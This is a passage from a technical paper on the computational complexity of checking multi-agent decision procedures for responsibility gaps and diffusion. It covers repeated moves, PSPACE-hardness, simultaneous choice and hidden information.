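Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers cannot rely on brute force, or on guessing a good procedure and then verifying it. This conclusion is stronger than a worst-case bound supports, because the hard cases may differ greatly from the procedures that institutions use. The Montana procedure, for example, has five endings, and one can check it by hand.

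### Repeated moves and hidden choices

In Jiang and Naumov's mechanisms, each agent acts only once. If agents can act again, the formula for an agent's power has to include its later moves, so it says that there is a first move such that for all replies there is a second move, and so on. Every additional turn can add two quantifier blocks. With no limit on the number of turns, checking for gaps is PSPACE-complete, even with two agents.

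A small change to the earlier reductions shows that checking for gaps is PSPACE-hard. Given a formula ∀x₁ ∃y₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₂ … φ, agent 1 chooses each xₖ and agent 2 chooses each yₖ. Agent 2 also chooses t at the end, and the constraint is φ ∧ t. If the formula is true, agent 2 can guarantee the constraint from the start. If it is false, agent 1 can play so that agent 2 is never able to guarantee the constraint, which leaves a gap. Agent 1 can never guarantee the constraint, so it is never responsible and the mechanism is always diffusion-free. Checking for both properties together is therefore also PSPACE-hard, and no longer easier than checking for gaps alone.

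Shi's algorithm needs no change to handle repeated moves, because the tree already includes them. But the limit on higher orders is weaker than for agents who act only once. Shi proves only that a tree with N endings has no gap of order N − 1.

Hiding information does not always make the check harder. If all the agents choose at the same time, what an agent could have guaranteed does not depend on what the others chose. The procedure is then gap-free if γ is always true or if at least one agent has a move that guarantees it, and checking this is a Sigma-2 problem. But a procedure that is easier to check may still be bad. In the three-lakes example, no factory can guarantee the survival of all the fish if the factories choose simultaneously, so every death leaves a responsibility gap. Mohsen and Naumov say that simultaneous choice is probably the worst option for anyone who wants individual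 responsibility.

Agents may also see only some of the earlier choices. If we require an agent to know that its move would have worked, the choices it cannot see join the "for all" block of cfᵢ. This adds no new block, so checking for diffusion remains in Pi-2 and checking for gaps in Pi-3. However, the argument that made it easier to check both properties together no longer works. It assumed that the last agent able to affect the outcome could choose between success and failure, but this agent may not know which move leads to which, as when a player has to match a hidden coin.

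The same problem affects Shi's results. She proves that a two-agent game never has a gap if seeing to an outcome also counts as responsibility. The proof requires that when one agent cannot guarantee an outcome, the other can guarantee the opposite. This is false for the coin game, and Shi leaves hidden information for later work.

Checking a design that combines hidden choices with repeated moves is harder if agents can forget. An agent that remembers everything it has seen can plan one move at a time, and the choices it never sees can go into a final "for all" block, so the check stays in PSPACE. For an agent that forgets, the plan can be exponentially longer than the formula, as it was for succinct models with partial information.
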